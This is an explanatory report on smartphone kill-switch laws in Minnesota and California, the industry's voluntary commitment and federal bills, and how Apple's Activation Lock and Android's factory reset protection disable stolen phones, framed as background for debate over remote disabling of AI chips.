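# Smartphone Kill-Switch Laws and What They Imply for Remote Disabling of AI Chips

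## Phone theft and the idea of a remote lock

A smartphone kill-switch law requires new smartphones to have a function that can make a stolen phone useless to the thief. Minnesota enacted the first such law in the United States in May 2014. California followed in August with a stricter one, and both began to apply on 1 July 2015. "Kill switch" is the popular name for any function that makes a device unusable on a remote command. Who can give that command matters most, and the name doesn't specify it. Under California's law, the phone's authorized user, usually the owner, can give the command.

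People now cite these laws in the debate over AI chips. Congress is close to requiring security mechanisms on the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, and some proposals would let a chip's maker or a government locate a smuggled chip or switch it off. Nvidia, which designs such chips, rejects the comparison with phones. Judging that comparison requires some knowledge of what the phone laws did and why they were passed.

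### The theft wave

Phone theft rose in American cities from about 2011, while many other kinds of crime declined. In *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, the criminologist Graham Farrell (2015) treats the rise as a case of new goods creating new crime, because people had begun carrying something expensive and easy to sell. In mid-2013, a top-of-the-range iPhone 5 cost more than $1,500 at one popular online retailer. New York police called the thefts "Apple-picking", and Browne, speaking for the department, said in MPR News' *New efforts to curb cellphone theft* (2013) that overall crime in the city would have fallen by one percent without them.

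Officials usually described phone theft by the share of robberies that involved a phone, and the figures varied by source. A California State Senate report, cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *California passes smart phone 'kill switch' law*, put the share at more than 50 percent in San Francisco and more than 75 percent in Oakland in 2012. The San Francisco district attorney's figures, cited in Djuhana (2015), *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect*, were 60 percent for San Francisco and up to 75 percent for Oakland.

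New York's numbers are harder to reconcile. In April 2012, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, announced a plan against phone theft, officials said that more than 40 percent of the city's robberies involved phones. The coalition of prosecutors that formed a year later put the 2012 share at 20 percent and called that a 40 percent rise on the year before, so the two figures cannot be based on the same count. AppleInsider's *New FCC, carrier database of stolen cellphones aims to reduce iPhone theft* gives a second-hand account of an internal police document that covered thefts of electronics rather than robberies. It listed 26,000 thefts in the first ten months of 2011, 81 percent of them involving phones.

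These shares don't measure how many robbers were after the phone. A robbery in which someone takes both a wallet and a phone counts as one involving a phone, but a lock on the phone might not have prevented it. Still, half of the 579 phone thefts on record in San Francisco between November 2012 and April 2013 involved physical violence, according to an IDG News Service investigation cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*. A quarter of the victims reported being threatened with a knife or gun.

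There were no official national statistics on phone theft, according to an FCC advisory panel's slides, *Technological Advisory Council* (2014), and estimates varied widely. Consumer Reports, a product-testing magazine, estimated from surveys that thieves stole phones from 1.6 million Americans in 2012 and 3.1 million in 2013. The FCC panel estimated about one million thefts a year. According to the International Business Times, it scaled up data from 21 police departments, which together served 20 million people, to the whole country. Police data miss thefts that victims don't report, and surveys depend on what people remember and whether they call a lost phone stolen.

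A 2014 House bill put the cost of phone theft to consumers at $30 billion a year and attributed the figure to the FCC. Farrell finds it "readily believable" when injuries, lost data and police time are added to the price of the handsets. But the figure deserves more doubt than he gives it, because it amounts to nearly $10,000 per theft using the Consumer Reports count and about $30,000 using the panel's.

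### What a thief could earn

Evidence on thieves' earnings is thin and consists mostly of buyers' list prices. In mid-2014 one Canadian recycling firm offered more than $200 for many smartphones and up to $400 for tablets sent in by mail. Sellers had to declare that they owned the device, but Farrell saw no sign that the firm checked. British recyclers paid similar prices. A store in Detroit bought electronics over the counter without checking identity, and people lined up along the street, some with dozens of devices. An experienced police officer suggested to Farrell that stealing two handsets a day was easier and more profitable than dealing drugs, though Farrell presents this as conjecture.

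Prices abroad could be higher. The New York attorney general's office said in a 2013 release, carried by Long Island Exchange, that iPhones sold for more than $2,000 in Hong Kong. The office was campaigning for a remote lock, and the figure looks more like what the final buyer paid than what the thief received.

Some stolen phones were exported, but nobody had measured how many. According to the police account in MPR News, about 75 percent of stolen devices stayed within New York's five boroughs, though officers had tracked some as far as the Dominican Republic. The 75 percent figure presumably leaves out phones that the police could not trace, and exported phones would be over-represented among those. The FCC's panel looked for national figures and reported in 2014 that the destination of the stolen phones was unknown.

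### IMEI numbers and blocklists

Carriers responded by refusing service to stolen phones. Every handset has a 15-digit serial number, the International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), much like a car's vehicle identification number. The SIM card carries a separate identity that the network uses for billing, so a thief can replace the victim's SIM card and keep using the phone.

An IMEI blocklist closes that route. When a customer reports a theft, the carrier suspends the SIM card and adds the handset's IMEI to its list. A phone transmits its IMEI to the network whenever it is turned on. The network checks the number against a database called an Equipment Identity Register and refuses to register the phone if it is listed. To stop thieves from switching to another carrier, carriers upload their lists to a shared database maintained by the GSM Association, the international industry body,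 and download each other's entries. In 2015 this exchange took place every 24 hours, according to the FCC's *Report of Technological Advisory Council (TAC) Subcommittee on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2015).

The shared database dates from 1996, but American carriers were late to adopt it. On 10 April 2012 the industry voluntarily committed to building databases that would keep stolen smartphones from being reactivated, according to a later progress report to the FCC by CTIA, the wireless trade association. FCC chairman Julius Genachowski (2012) told a senator that participating carriers would have their databases running within six months. Linking the databases was to take about a year.

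Blocklists work only where carriers apply them. In 2012, only eight countries had every carrier connected to the international database and sharing its list daily, and another 16 were partly connected. The main destinations for trafficked handsets had little or no blocking, so a phone blocked on AT&T's network could work normally once shipped there. Three years later, the FCC's panel found that many foreign carriers and some of the smaller American ones still did not block stolen phones at all.

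Thieves could also get around a block without sending the phone abroad. A reseller could use software to replace the blocked IMEI with one copied from a legitimate phone. Britain made this a crime in 2002, but the United States had not done so by 2015, and websites there openly advertised the service. A British study cited by Farrell estimated that 5 to 8 percent of phones in use in the UK had altered IMEIs. Farrell notes that carriers could detect altered phones by searching for duplicate IMEIs, since two phones with the same number cannot both be genuine, and that Vodafone's Irish network had done this successfully. Manufacturers also made IMEIs harder to change, some by storing them on a chip that software cannot rewrite.

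Blocklists also depend on victims to report their stolen phones. An owner without insurance gains little from doing so, because the phone is already gone and most of the benefit goes to other people, whose phones become slightly less worth stealing.

### Remote disabling, and some terms

All these weaknesses come from putting the block in the network, where its reach depends on each carrier's cooperation. The alternative is to put it in the phone. In this report, remote disabling means making a device unusable from a distance, whether or not anyone can undo it. An IMEI block is a borderline case because the carrier cuts off the phone's network service but leaves the phone otherwise intact. The lock that prosecutors wanted would act on the phone itself, so it would work in any country. Such a lock is usually owner-controlled, meaning that the authorized user triggers and reverses it with their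 own credentials.

An authorized user can reverse a soft lock, while a hard lock disables the device permanently. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Minnesota's law and a federal bill of the same year called for soft locks, but that the prosecutors' campaign wanted a hard one. The campaign's slogan, that stolen phones should be "inoperable on any network, anywhere in the world", could describe either kind of lock.

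A hard lock permanently disables the phone, even if the owner later finds it or someone triggered the lock by mistake. A soft lock has to be reversible, and Farrell worried that thieves would learn to reverse it, just as they had learned to rewrite IMEI numbers. This was a prediction, made before the locks were widespread.

Remote locks also differ in whether they are on by default. Users have to turn on an opt-in lock themselves, whereas a default-on lock is active unless they turn it off. American officials often called default-on locks "opt-out". The Benton Institute's *Chairman Wheeler Challenges Wireless Industry to Adopt Theft-Prevention Technologies on Mobile Phones* records the FCC's definition, under which locking and wiping are active on all phones until consumers disable them.

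The default setting matters because a thief usually cannot tell whether a phone's lock is on. If few owners have turned theirs on, stealing phones is still likely to be profitable, and the owners who did turn it on lose their phones anyway. The San Francisco district attorney and the sponsor of California's bill made this argument against voluntary measures, which in their view left too much to individual consumers. If the lock is on in most phones, thieves can expect most of the phones they steal to be worth little.

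Some designs fall between opt-in and opt-out. In December 2014 the FCC's panel said opt-out should be the norm, but the baseline it recommended was a phone that prompts its user to enable the lock during setup, so a user who skips the prompt has no lock. Later that month, in *Comments Sought on Technological Advisory Council Report on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2014), the FCC asked the public about making the anti-theft functions operational by default on every device.

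### The people and organizations involved

George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney, blamed the wireless industry for failing to safeguard its products. He and Eric Schneiderman, the attorney general of New York State, launched the Secure Our Smartphones initiative, a coalition of prosecutors, police chiefs and other officials that pressed the industry to make stolen phones useless. IndustryWeek's *Initiative Takes Aim at Smartphone Theft* (2013) dates the launch to 13 June 2013. The coalition soon had members abroad, including London's mayor, who announced his support that August in *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013).

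Only the phone makers and the developers of phone operating systems could build a lock into the device, and there were few of them. Michael Virtanen of the Associated Press reported in *Crime data show iPhone 'kill switch' cuts thefts* that Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's systems ran 97 percent of American smartphones. The carriers, chiefly AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, sold the network service and ran the blocklists. Their trade association, CTIA, also represented manufacturers and preferred voluntary commitments and federal rules to laws that differed from state to state.

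### Timeline, 2013 to 2015

- **September 2013.** Apple adds Activation Lock to the iPhone. The feature refuses to set up an erased phone without the previous owner's account credentials.
- **February 2014.** State senator Mark Leno introduces the California bill, SB 962, and Representative José Serrano of New York introduces a federal one, the Smartphone Theft Prevention Act.
- **14 May 2014.** Governor Mark Dayton signs Minnesota's law, the first in the country.
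- **June 2014.** Secure Our Smartphones publishes a report on thefts since Activation Lock, and says that Google and Microsoft will build a kill switch into the next versions of their systems. The FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, orders a working group on phone theft.
- **11 August 2014.** California's legislature passes SB 962, which had failed in the State Senate at its first attempt. Governor Jerry Brown signs it later that month.
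- **4 December 2014.** The FCC's working group presents its findings.
- **1 July 2015.** The California and Minnesota requirements begin to apply. The industry's voluntary commitment to provide anti-theft functions falls due the same month.

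## What the Minnesota and California laws require

The Minnesota and California kill-switch laws both began to apply on 1 July 2015. California's law describes a lock in some detail, but the two sentences in Minnesota's law on what a phone must have don't mention one.

### Minnesota's "antitheft functionality"

The first article of the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241*, now section 325F.698 of the state's statutes, requires any new smartphone manufactured on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in Minnesota to have "preloaded antitheft functionality" or be capable of downloading it, at no cost to buyers. The section defines a smartphone as a device with a mobile operating system, advanced computing capability, a network connection and the ability to run on LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard. It excludes basic phones, laptops, tablets and e-readers. It doesn't define "antitheft functionality"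 or specify who may lock a phone, whether the lock must survive a reset or whether the owner must be able to reverse it. It also states no penalty.

MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* quotes Sean Hollister of The Verge, who objected that Minnesota's law "doesn't actually require a kill switch at all". He was right about the wording. A tool that only shows the owner where the phone is could arguably count as antitheft functionality, and any phone that can download such a tool for free would then comply.

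News reports overstated what the Minnesota law requires. The Associated Press' *MN "kill switch" bill signed into law* described a requirement for remote shut-off on smartphones and tablets, but the statute excludes tablets. The Christian Science Monitor said Minnesota called for a soft lock, but the enacted text contains no such requirement.

Both descriptions are closer to a bill that the Minnesota House set aside. The March version of the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 1952* (2014) used the term "kill switch" and defined it by four functions:

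- It had to lock the user's data, so that only the user or a police officer with a search warrant could reach it.
- It had to stop the phone's core functions from working on any carrier's network in the world.
- It had to keep the phone from being reactivated without a passcode, even after someone reprogrammed it, restarted it or took out the SIM card.
- The owner had to be able to reverse it after recovering the phone.

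Carriers and manufacturers were jointly liable for compliance, and a carrier that served a non-compliant phone had to insure it against theft at its own expense. This bill was already softer than the House's first version, which would have applied six months earlier, from January 2015, according to the summary in *H.F. 1952* (Eleff, 2014). An amendment from Minnesota House Research (2014) then replaced "functionality that can" disable the phone with "technology designed to" disable it, which presumably protected companies whose locks sometimes failed.

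On 6 May the House indefinitely postponed its own bill and took up the Senate's instead, according to the legislative tracker Open States (*HF 1952*, 2014). It passed the Senate bill 73 to 58 two days later, the Associated Press (2014) reported. The law that Governor Dayton signed omits all four functions, the joint liability and the insurance.

Minnesota's act does not define "antitheft functionality", but the legislature's *SF 1740 Senate Long Description* puts "kill switch" in brackets after the term, treating the two as synonyms. The act also required manufacturers, operating system providers and carriers to tell the legislature by 15 January 2015 which functions their baseline tool would have and how people with disabilities would operate it. Seventeen companies answered together in the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*. Their baseline was the four functions that CTIA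 had already promised, including a lock. The companies therefore supplied the meaning of the undefined term, and nothing in the act obliges a manufacturer to keep to the report.

The second article of chapter 241 regulates the trade in used phones and is much more exacting. It is aimed at businesses like the Detroit store in Farrell's example, which bought electronics without checking identity. From 1 July 2014, a year before the phone requirement, dealers had to record each seller's name, address and photo-ID number, along with a signed statement that the phone was not stolen. Dealers must keep these records for three years and film the faces of sellers who come into the shop. They can't buy from anyone under 18 or pay in cash. Police with probable cause to think a phone is stolen can stop its sale for 30 days. A dealer who intentionally breaks any of these rules commits a misdemeanor.

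Online marketplaces don't have to keep the records, and the article exempts the trade-in programs of carriers and manufacturers. It also doesn't cover pawnbrokers (Eleff, 2014, *Chapter 241*). A Minnesota shop that knowingly paid cash for a used phone still risked prosecution, whereas the section on new phones set no punishment.

### California's section 22761, clause by clause

California's law, *Section 22761* of the California Code (2017), covers much the same phones as Minnesota's but specifies that each must include a "technological solution" that can make the phone's essential features inoperable to an unauthorized user. The solution can be software, hardware or both, and the manufacturer or operating system provider must supply it.

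California's law defines a smartphone's "essential features" as voice calls, text messages and internet browsing, including the use of apps. The definition excludes calls and texts to 911, emergency alerts and calls to an emergency number the owner has chosen in advance. It also excludes any function the lock needs to work, because a completely disabled phone could not be unlocked again. The law doesn't require the phone to erase the user's data.

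**The lock command.** Under the California law, a phone has to lock once someone has initiated the lock and the phone has received the command. A manufacturer therefore doesn't break the law if a thief switches the phone off or keeps it away from any signal. The law doesn't specify who may initiate the lock. Only the "authorized user" can restore a locked phone or reactivate it on a network, but the law doesn't define that term. The authorized user is ordinarily the owner, but it is unclear who that user is when an employer bought the phone and an employee carries it. A separate clause makes government requests to cut off service through the lock subject to section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code.

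California's law requires a phone to prompt the authorized user to enable the lock during initial setup. *SB 962* (2014), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection, described an "opt-out" design in which the lock comes on unless the user declines. A San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government Technology likewise said the lock would be on for a customer who accepted all the default settings. But the statute mentions only the prompt, so a phone that asks a neutral question and leaves the lock off if the user skips the screen would seem to comply.

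The committee's analysts had a reason to want more than that, because deterrence depends on most phones being locked. They compared this to herd immunity, which can require vaccinating 80 to 95 percent of a population, but didn't estimate what share of phones would be enough.

The authorized user can turn the lock off, or decline to turn it on, at any time. Only that user, or someone the user has specifically selected, may carry out the physical steps, so a shop assistant can't disable the lock unless the customer asks.

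California's law requires that the authorized user be able to restore the phone if they get it back, so it calls for a soft lock. Once enabled, the lock must also withstand a hard reset, which returns the phone to its factory state, and an operating system downgrade. Otherwise a thief could erase the phone and set it up as new, or install an older version of the software that had no lock.

**Liability.** A seller who knowingly sells a non-compliant phone at retail may have to pay a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone. Only the state attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue for the money. A manufacturer that sells through other companies' shops faces no penalty under the section, but it has a commercial reason to comply. Without a compliant phone, it would be "shut out of the massive California smartphone market", according to the Assembly committee's analysts.

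If thieves find a way around the lock, the seller is liable only if the manufacturer or operating system provider told the seller before the sale that no patch or other solution could fix the flaw. The section doesn't require anyone to repair the lock on phones already sold. Buyers can't sue a shop just because the lock failed, though they can sue on other grounds, such as false advertising.

The law doesn't apply to second-hand sales or to phones held as collateral for a loan. It also exempts models introduced before 1 January 2015 that the manufacturer "cannot reasonably" re-engineer. That exemption has no end date, so an old model could stay on sale for years without a lock. The section names no agency to decide what is reasonable or to test whether a lock works, which leaves both questions to a court.

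Cities and counties may not impose their own requirements for such locks on manufacturers, operating system providers, carriers or retailers. Companies may still offer additional anti-theft tools.

### How SB 962 changed on its way to becoming law

State senator Mark Leno's bill was stricter at first. The February text of *California Senate Bill SB962* (2014) covered tablets as well as phones, and it applied to every device sold from 1 January 2015, regardless of when it was made. Shops had to sell each device with the lock already enabled. The owner could then turn it off, but shop staff could not do it for them. Carriers could not write contracts that required or encouraged customers to disable the lock. Sellers in breach owed the penalty even if they did not know about the defect. This version did not require the lock to be reversible.

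A Senate committee approved the bill by 6 votes to 2 on 1 April, but it failed on the Senate floor on 24 April. LegiScan's *CA SB962* (2014) records a vote of 19 to 17 in favour, with four senators not voting. The bill needed 21 votes to pass, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *SB 962* (2014). The senators then agreed by 37 to 0 to let Leno try again.

The next version of the California bill, dated 5 May, no longer limited carriers' contracts and required the lock to be reversible. It also removed tablets and moved the start date to 1 July 2015, for phones manufactured from then on. Instead of requiring phones to be sold with the lock enabled, it required a prompt to the user. This change weakened the bill as a deterrent more than any other, because it made the number of locked phones depend on how each company designs the screen and what its customers choose. The Senate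 passed this version by 26 to 8 on 8 May. According to Leno, quoted in *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances* (Thompson, 2014), changes to the bill had ended Apple's and Microsoft's opposition.

Retailers' liability was still unsettled. KQED reported that in the May debate, senators from both parties objected that shops could be fined for phones they had neither built nor programmed. Leno agreed to consider limiting the fines to sellers who acted with malicious intent. The California Legislature's text of 2 June instead limited them to sellers who acted knowingly. It also let only public prosecutors sue and protected shops from claims over hacked locks. The same amendments deleted some criticism of the industry from the bill's findings, including a statement that it had been slow to adopt the technology and a $7.8 billion figure for the four largest carriers' income from theft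 and loss insurance.

Ten days later, another round of amendments changed "rightful owner" to "authorized user" and added the condition that the command must reach the phone. The California Legislature's 1 July text put the opt-out clause in nearly its final form. The last changes, on 4 August, exempted older models and banned local rules. The ban on local rules pre-empted an ordinance that San Francisco supervisor London Breed had proposed after the bill's first defeat.

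Two Assembly committees approved the bill in June, 11 to 3 and 9 to 5, and the full Assembly passed it 53 to 20 on 7 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 28 to 8 on 11 August, and Governor Brown signed the bill on 25 August. The penalty range and the requirement to withstand a hard reset had not changed since February.

### The industry's commitment and the federal bill

On 15 April, while the Senate was considering the bill, the industry group CTIA announced its *Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* (2014). Manufacturers and operating system providers promised a free anti-theft tool, preloaded or downloadable, on new models "first manufactured after July 2015". The tool would erase the user's data remotely, make the phone inoperable to an unauthorized user, prevent reactivation without the user's permission, and let the user reverse the lock after recovering the phone.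 Carriers promised to permit such tools on the phones they sold. Fourteen companies had signed when the commitment was announced, including Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft and the four largest carriers.

The wording made these terms weaker than California's in two ways. The commitment excluded any model already in production before July 2015, even if the factory kept making it for years. Companies also had to prevent reactivation only "to the extent technologically feasible", which left them to judge what was feasible.

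In Congress, the *Smartphone Theft Prevention Act*, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced on 12 February 2014, gave the main duty to carriers. It required them to provide a remote function that could erase a phone's data and disable the phone on any network in the world. Manufacturers and importers had to configure their devices so that carriers could provide this function. The bill stated that only the account holder (the person with the mobile contract) or someone that person had authorized could give the command.

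Some of its requirements were hard to meet. The function had to disable a phone "even if the device is turned off", although a phone that is off can't receive a command. Presumably a carrier would have blocked the phone on its network and locked it once someone turned it on. The account holder also had to be able to reverse a deletion, which is possible only with a backup. The FCC could exempt companies whose technology achieved the same result another way.

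| | Minnesota law | California law | CTIA commitment | Federal bill of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | New smartphones | New smartphones | New smartphone models | Phones and other devices with mobile service |
| Start | Made from 1 July 2015 | Made from 1 July 2015, except some older models | Models first made after July 2015 | Made or imported from 1 January 2015 |
| Function | Undefined | Lock | Lock and remote erasure | Lock and remote erasure |
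| Must survive a reset | Not stated | Yes | Where feasible | Yes |
| Who can lock the phone | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Account holder |
| Who can reverse the lock | Not stated | Authorized user | Authorized user | Account holder |
| Setup | Preloaded or downloadable | Included at sale, with a prompt | Preloaded or downloadable | Available on the device, no prompt |
| Extra fee | Banned | Not mentioned | None | Banned |
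| Penalty | None stated | $500 to $2,500 per phone, for knowing retail sales | None | FCC fines |

The federal bill never reached a vote. LegiScan's *Smartphone Theft Prevention Act* (2014) records no action after its referral to the Senate commerce committee. The House version had 17 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no major action after 21 February 2014, according to ProPublica's *Smartphone Theft Prevention Act* (2014). Klobuchar tried again in April 2015 with a bill that borrowed from California's approach, but it also died in committee. According to LegiScan's *Smartphone Theft Prevention Act of 2015* (2015), it would have required phones to prompt the account holder to enable the functions during setup and allowed only the account holder to opt out.

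### What phones already had

Opponents of the California bill argued that it required something customers could already get. In a statement reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 962* (2014), the San Jose Silicon Valley Chamber of Commerce said that most operating systems developed in Silicon Valley could already lock, erase or disable a phone remotely. The statement was largely true, but it did not address what happened when a thief reset the phone.

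The industry's *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality* describes what companies offered about six months before the laws applied. Apple's Activation Lock already survived a reset. Google's Android Device Manager could locate, lock and erase a phone, but the report described no account lock that survived a factory reset. Resetting the phone removed Microsoft's remote lock, which the company promised to fix by July 2015. Samsung had a lock that survived resets on most versions of its Galaxy S5 and some versions of the Galaxy Note 3, but customers had to activate it themselves. LG planned to introduce such a lock in early 2015.

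Minnesota's law added little to the phones themselves. It required the anti-theft tool to be free, which mattered because some anti-theft apps charged a fee, and it required companies to describe their plans publicly. The commitment went further for manufacturers other than Apple because it set a date for blocking reactivation. California's law legally required the lock to withstand a reset, without the exception for feasibility, and added the setup prompt. Apple already had the lock, so the main additions for its phones were the prompt and the limits on who could turn the lock off.

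It is harder to say how much of the change in 2015 the laws caused, because the deadlines nearly coincided and companies had no reason to record which obligation they were acting on. Samsung said it would add its lock to more models "for compliance with state laws", while Microsoft cited both the commitment and Minnesota's law. Leno criticized Minnesota's law as he had voluntary tools, calling it "opt-in" and therefore no "universal deterrent".

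### Since 2015

On 1 July 2015, the day both laws began to apply, CTIA's *Wireless Industry Delivers on Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment* (2015) announced that the industry had kept its promise. FCC chairman Tom Wheeler asked the industry to do more, and in October CTIA (2015) added a term that models first manufactured after July 2016 would give users a readily available option to enable or disable the tool. The new term still did not require the lock to be on by default. In July 2016 Wheeler accepted in *Chairman Wheeler Statement on Fulfillment of Smartphone Anti-Theft Commitment by CTIA* (2016) that the companies had done what they promised.

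Minnesota has not amended its section since 2014, according to the history line in Minnesota Statutes' *Smartphone Antitheft Protection* (2025), so "antitheft functionality" remains undefined. California had not amended its section by 2017. It is unclear whether a prosecutor has ever sought the California penalty. A prosecutor would have to prove that a retailer knowingly sold a non-compliant phone, and retailers had little occasion to sell one once the large manufacturers had built in their own locks.

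## Owner control and how a stolen phone is disabled

The large manufacturers' locks mostly don't depend on a command sent after the theft. Apple's Activation Lock is already on when a thief takes the phone and takes effect when someone tries to set the phone up again. Android's equivalent, factory reset protection, works at the same point. Both systems also let the owner lock the screen remotely, which is closer to what most people imagine a "kill switch" does, but a screen lock alone doesn't stop a thief who erases the phone.

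### Activation Lock, step by step

During an iPhone's first setup, Find My turns on automatically if Location Services is on when the owner signs in to iCloud, Apple's online service. Find My then turns on Activation Lock. Apple stores the owner's account on its activation servers and links it to that phone, according to Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices*. An owner who never signs in to iCloud doesn't get Activation Lock. 9to5Mac (2017) dates this default to iOS 8, one version after the lock was introduced.

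The owner of a stolen iPhone can sign in to Apple's website from any browser, pick the phone from a list and mark it as lost. The owner can skip the usual two-factor code, according to Apple's *Use Lost Mode in Find Devices on iCloud.com*, presumably because the code might go to the missing phone. In Lost Mode the phone can't be unlocked without its passcode, and an owner who never set one creates it when marking the phone as lost. The owner can track the phone on a map and display a message with a contact number on its screen. Apple suspends the payment cards on the phone and emails the owner a confirmation. The phone can still receive calls. If it is offline, the message appears only once it reconnects.

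Lost Mode protects the owner's data, but the thief may only want to sell the phone. The ordinary way to erase it requires the passcode or the account password, so the thief has to force a reset. That clears the owner's data but leaves Apple's record of the owner's account in place.

The thief then starts setup as if the phone were new. After the Wi-Fi selection screen, the phone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server, a digital approval needed to finish setup. According to Apple's *Activation Lock security*, a locked phone then displays a prompt for the credentials of the user who turned on the lock, and setup can't continue without them. The screen reads "iPhone Locked to Owner" and shows a few characters of the account name to help the owner remember which account to use.

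The thief would have reached the same screen even if the owner had never marked the phone as lost. In a guide from early 2022, Apple described Activation Lock as working "in the background", while Lost Mode shows anyone who finds the phone that it belongs to someone. The phone is hard to resell even if the victim doesn't notice the theft for a day or never reports it. The activation check doesn't require a report from the victim or cooperation from a carrier, both of which IMEI blocklists need.

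An owner who gets the phone back can end Lost Mode by entering the passcode, or set up an erased phone with the account password. The owner can also remove Activation Lock remotely by removing the phone from the account on the web, as MacDailyNews' *How to remove Activation Lock on an Apple device* (2024) explains. Because the owner can reverse it, Activation Lock is a soft lock, as California requires. According to MacRumors' *California Law Now Requires All Smartphones to Have Built-In Kill Switches*, Apple's feature probably already satisfied the California bill when Governor Brown signed it.

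### Factory reset protection and Remote Lock on Android

Google uses factory reset protection to counter thieves who reset stolen phones. Samsung's *Re-enter my Google account after a Factory Reset* dates the feature to Android 5.1. The protection turns on by default when the owner adds a Google account to the phone. Google also tells owners to set a screen lock.

A thief who resets a protected phone with its buttons has to enter the old PIN, password or pattern, or sign in with any Google account, other than a guest's, that was added and synced on the phone before the reset. According to Google's *Help prevent others from using your device without permission*, someone who can do neither "won't be able to use the device at all".

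Apple keeps the record of a locked iPhone on its servers, whereas an Android phone stores its locked state on the device. Android Authority inferred the likely mechanism from changes to Android's code. The phone holds two copies of a secret key, one with the user's data and one in a separate storage area that a reset doesn't clear. Each time the phone starts normally, it uses the first copy to turn off reset protection. A forced reset erases that copy, so the protection stays on until someone proves ownership. Android Developers' *PersistentDataBlockManager* is consistent with this account, defining the protection as active when an "untrusted factory reset" has wiped the secrets that would deactivate it.

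For years, the weak point in Android's factory reset protection was the setup software, which both decided whether the protection applied and enforced it, although Google had designed it for convenience rather than security. Bigdogburr (2024), a member of Google's team, acknowledged in *Enhanced Factory Reset Protection in Android 15* that technically skilled thieves had found ways past the protection, and wrote that the new version moved enforcement "deep into the system". On Android 15, skipping the setup screens no longer turns the protection off, and the phone refuses new accounts, a new PIN and new apps until someone verifies ownership. Farrell's worry that thieves would learn to reverse soft locks was therefore justified for older Android phones. Google's post gives no figures, so it is harder to judge how well the fix has held up.

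Android owners can lock a phone's screen remotely in two ways. They can sign in to Find Hub, Google's counterpart to Find My, and lock, locate or erase the phone. This can be difficult just after a theft, because signing in on a borrowed device may require a code from the stolen phone. Remote Lock is quicker. The owner goes to a web page, enters the phone's number and passes a test meant to block automated requests, and the screen locks. According to Google's *Protect your personal data against theft*, the phone must have a screen lock, an active SIM card, a verified number and an internet connection. If it is offline, it locks when it reconnects. Only someone holding the phone can then unlock it, using the normal screen lock.

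Remote Lock was convenient because it required very little proof. Until September 2025, anyone who knew a phone's number could lock it (Android Authority, *Android Remote Lock stops letting anyone who knows your number lock your*, 2025). Google then added an optional security question. A prankster can do little damage, because the owner can unlock the screen and the Remote Lock page allows only two remote locks in 24 hours. In January 2026, Google announced that Remote Lock would be on by default for new phones activated in Brazil (*New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates*, 2026).

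Some Android locks need no remote command. Theft Detection Lock uses motion sensors and wireless signals to detect when someone grabs the phone and runs, cycles or drives off, and then locks the screen. Offline Device Lock locks the screen when a phone in use has been without internet for a short time. This covers a case that California's law leaves open, in which a thief cuts the connection before a lock command arrives. These locks protect the data on a phone that was unlocked when the thief took it, but factory reset protection is still needed to make the handset worthless after a reset.

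### Four powers behind "owner control"

"Owner control" usually combines four separate powers: to trigger the lock, to reverse it, to opt out of it, and to run the system that enforces it. The owner of an ordinary personal phone has the first three, while the manufacturer or operating system provider runs the enforcing system.

| | Activation Lock | Lost Mode | Android factory reset protection | Android Remote Lock |
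|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who triggers it | Owner, by having Find My on | Owner, through the Apple account | Owner, by adding a Google account; it takes effect after a forced reset | Anyone with the phone number and, if the owner set one, the security answer |
| Who can reverse it | Anyone with the account password or passcode; Apple, on proof of purchase | Anyone with the passcode or the account | Anyone with the screen lock or an account already on the phone | Anyone with the screen lock |
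| How to opt out | Turn off Find My | Turn off Find My | Remove the Google account | Turn it off in settings |
| What enforces it | Apple's activation servers | Apple's Find My service and the phone | The phone's software and Google's sign-in system | Google's website and the phone |

The table uses the word "anyone" because these systems check whether a person knows a password or passcode, not whether that person owns the phone. The person who knows it is usually the owner.

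Because Apple runs the server, it can reverse Activation Lock without the owner's password. In 2021 it opened a web page where customers could request this (MacRumors, *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests*, 2021). Apple reviews evidence such as proof of purchase, and if it agrees to unlock the phone, it permanently erases the phone's data. For someone who has forgotten a password and can't reset it, this may be the only way back in. Apple warned in its 2022 guide that such owners "might be unable to use or reactivate" their devices. An owner's power to reverse the lock therefore depends partly on Apple's judgement about who the owner is.

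Every iPhone needs a certificate from Apple's servers to complete setup, so Apple could also refuse one to a phone that nobody had asked it to lock. The law and Apple's rules for its servers require the owner's consent, but the technology would work without it. An iPhone contacts the activation server when someone activates or restores it, so refusing a certificate wouldn't stop a phone that is already in use. Apple also operates Lost Mode, which does act on a phone in use. Whether a government or an attacker could exploit this arrangement is a separate question, which also arises for AI chips that a maker could disable through its own servers.

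Android divides control slightly differently. The phone stores its own locked state, and someone who knows the old screen lock can unlock it without a Google password. Google still writes the software that enforces the lock and runs the sign-in system that most locked-out owners would turn to, though that help has limits. In October 2025, a commenter on Google's post about Android 15 asked whether legitimate owners who had accidentally triggered the protection could get help recovering their phones, and later replies didn't answer.

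### A thief who knows the passcode

For years, a thief who knew an iPhone's passcode could disable its theft protection. Thieves watched people type their passcodes in public and then stole the phones. With the passcode, a thief could read saved passwords, empty bank accounts and turn off Find My, which also turned off Activation Lock. The thief could then sell the phone without the lock. Apple's server had received a valid instruction from someone with the right credentials, so the method did not depend on a flaw in the server.

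A thief who steals a phone and learns its passcode gains the owner's powers to reverse the lock and to opt out. Apple (2025) called this threat "much more rare" than ordinary theft, in which the thief can't get past the passcode, but it is still a serious weakness.

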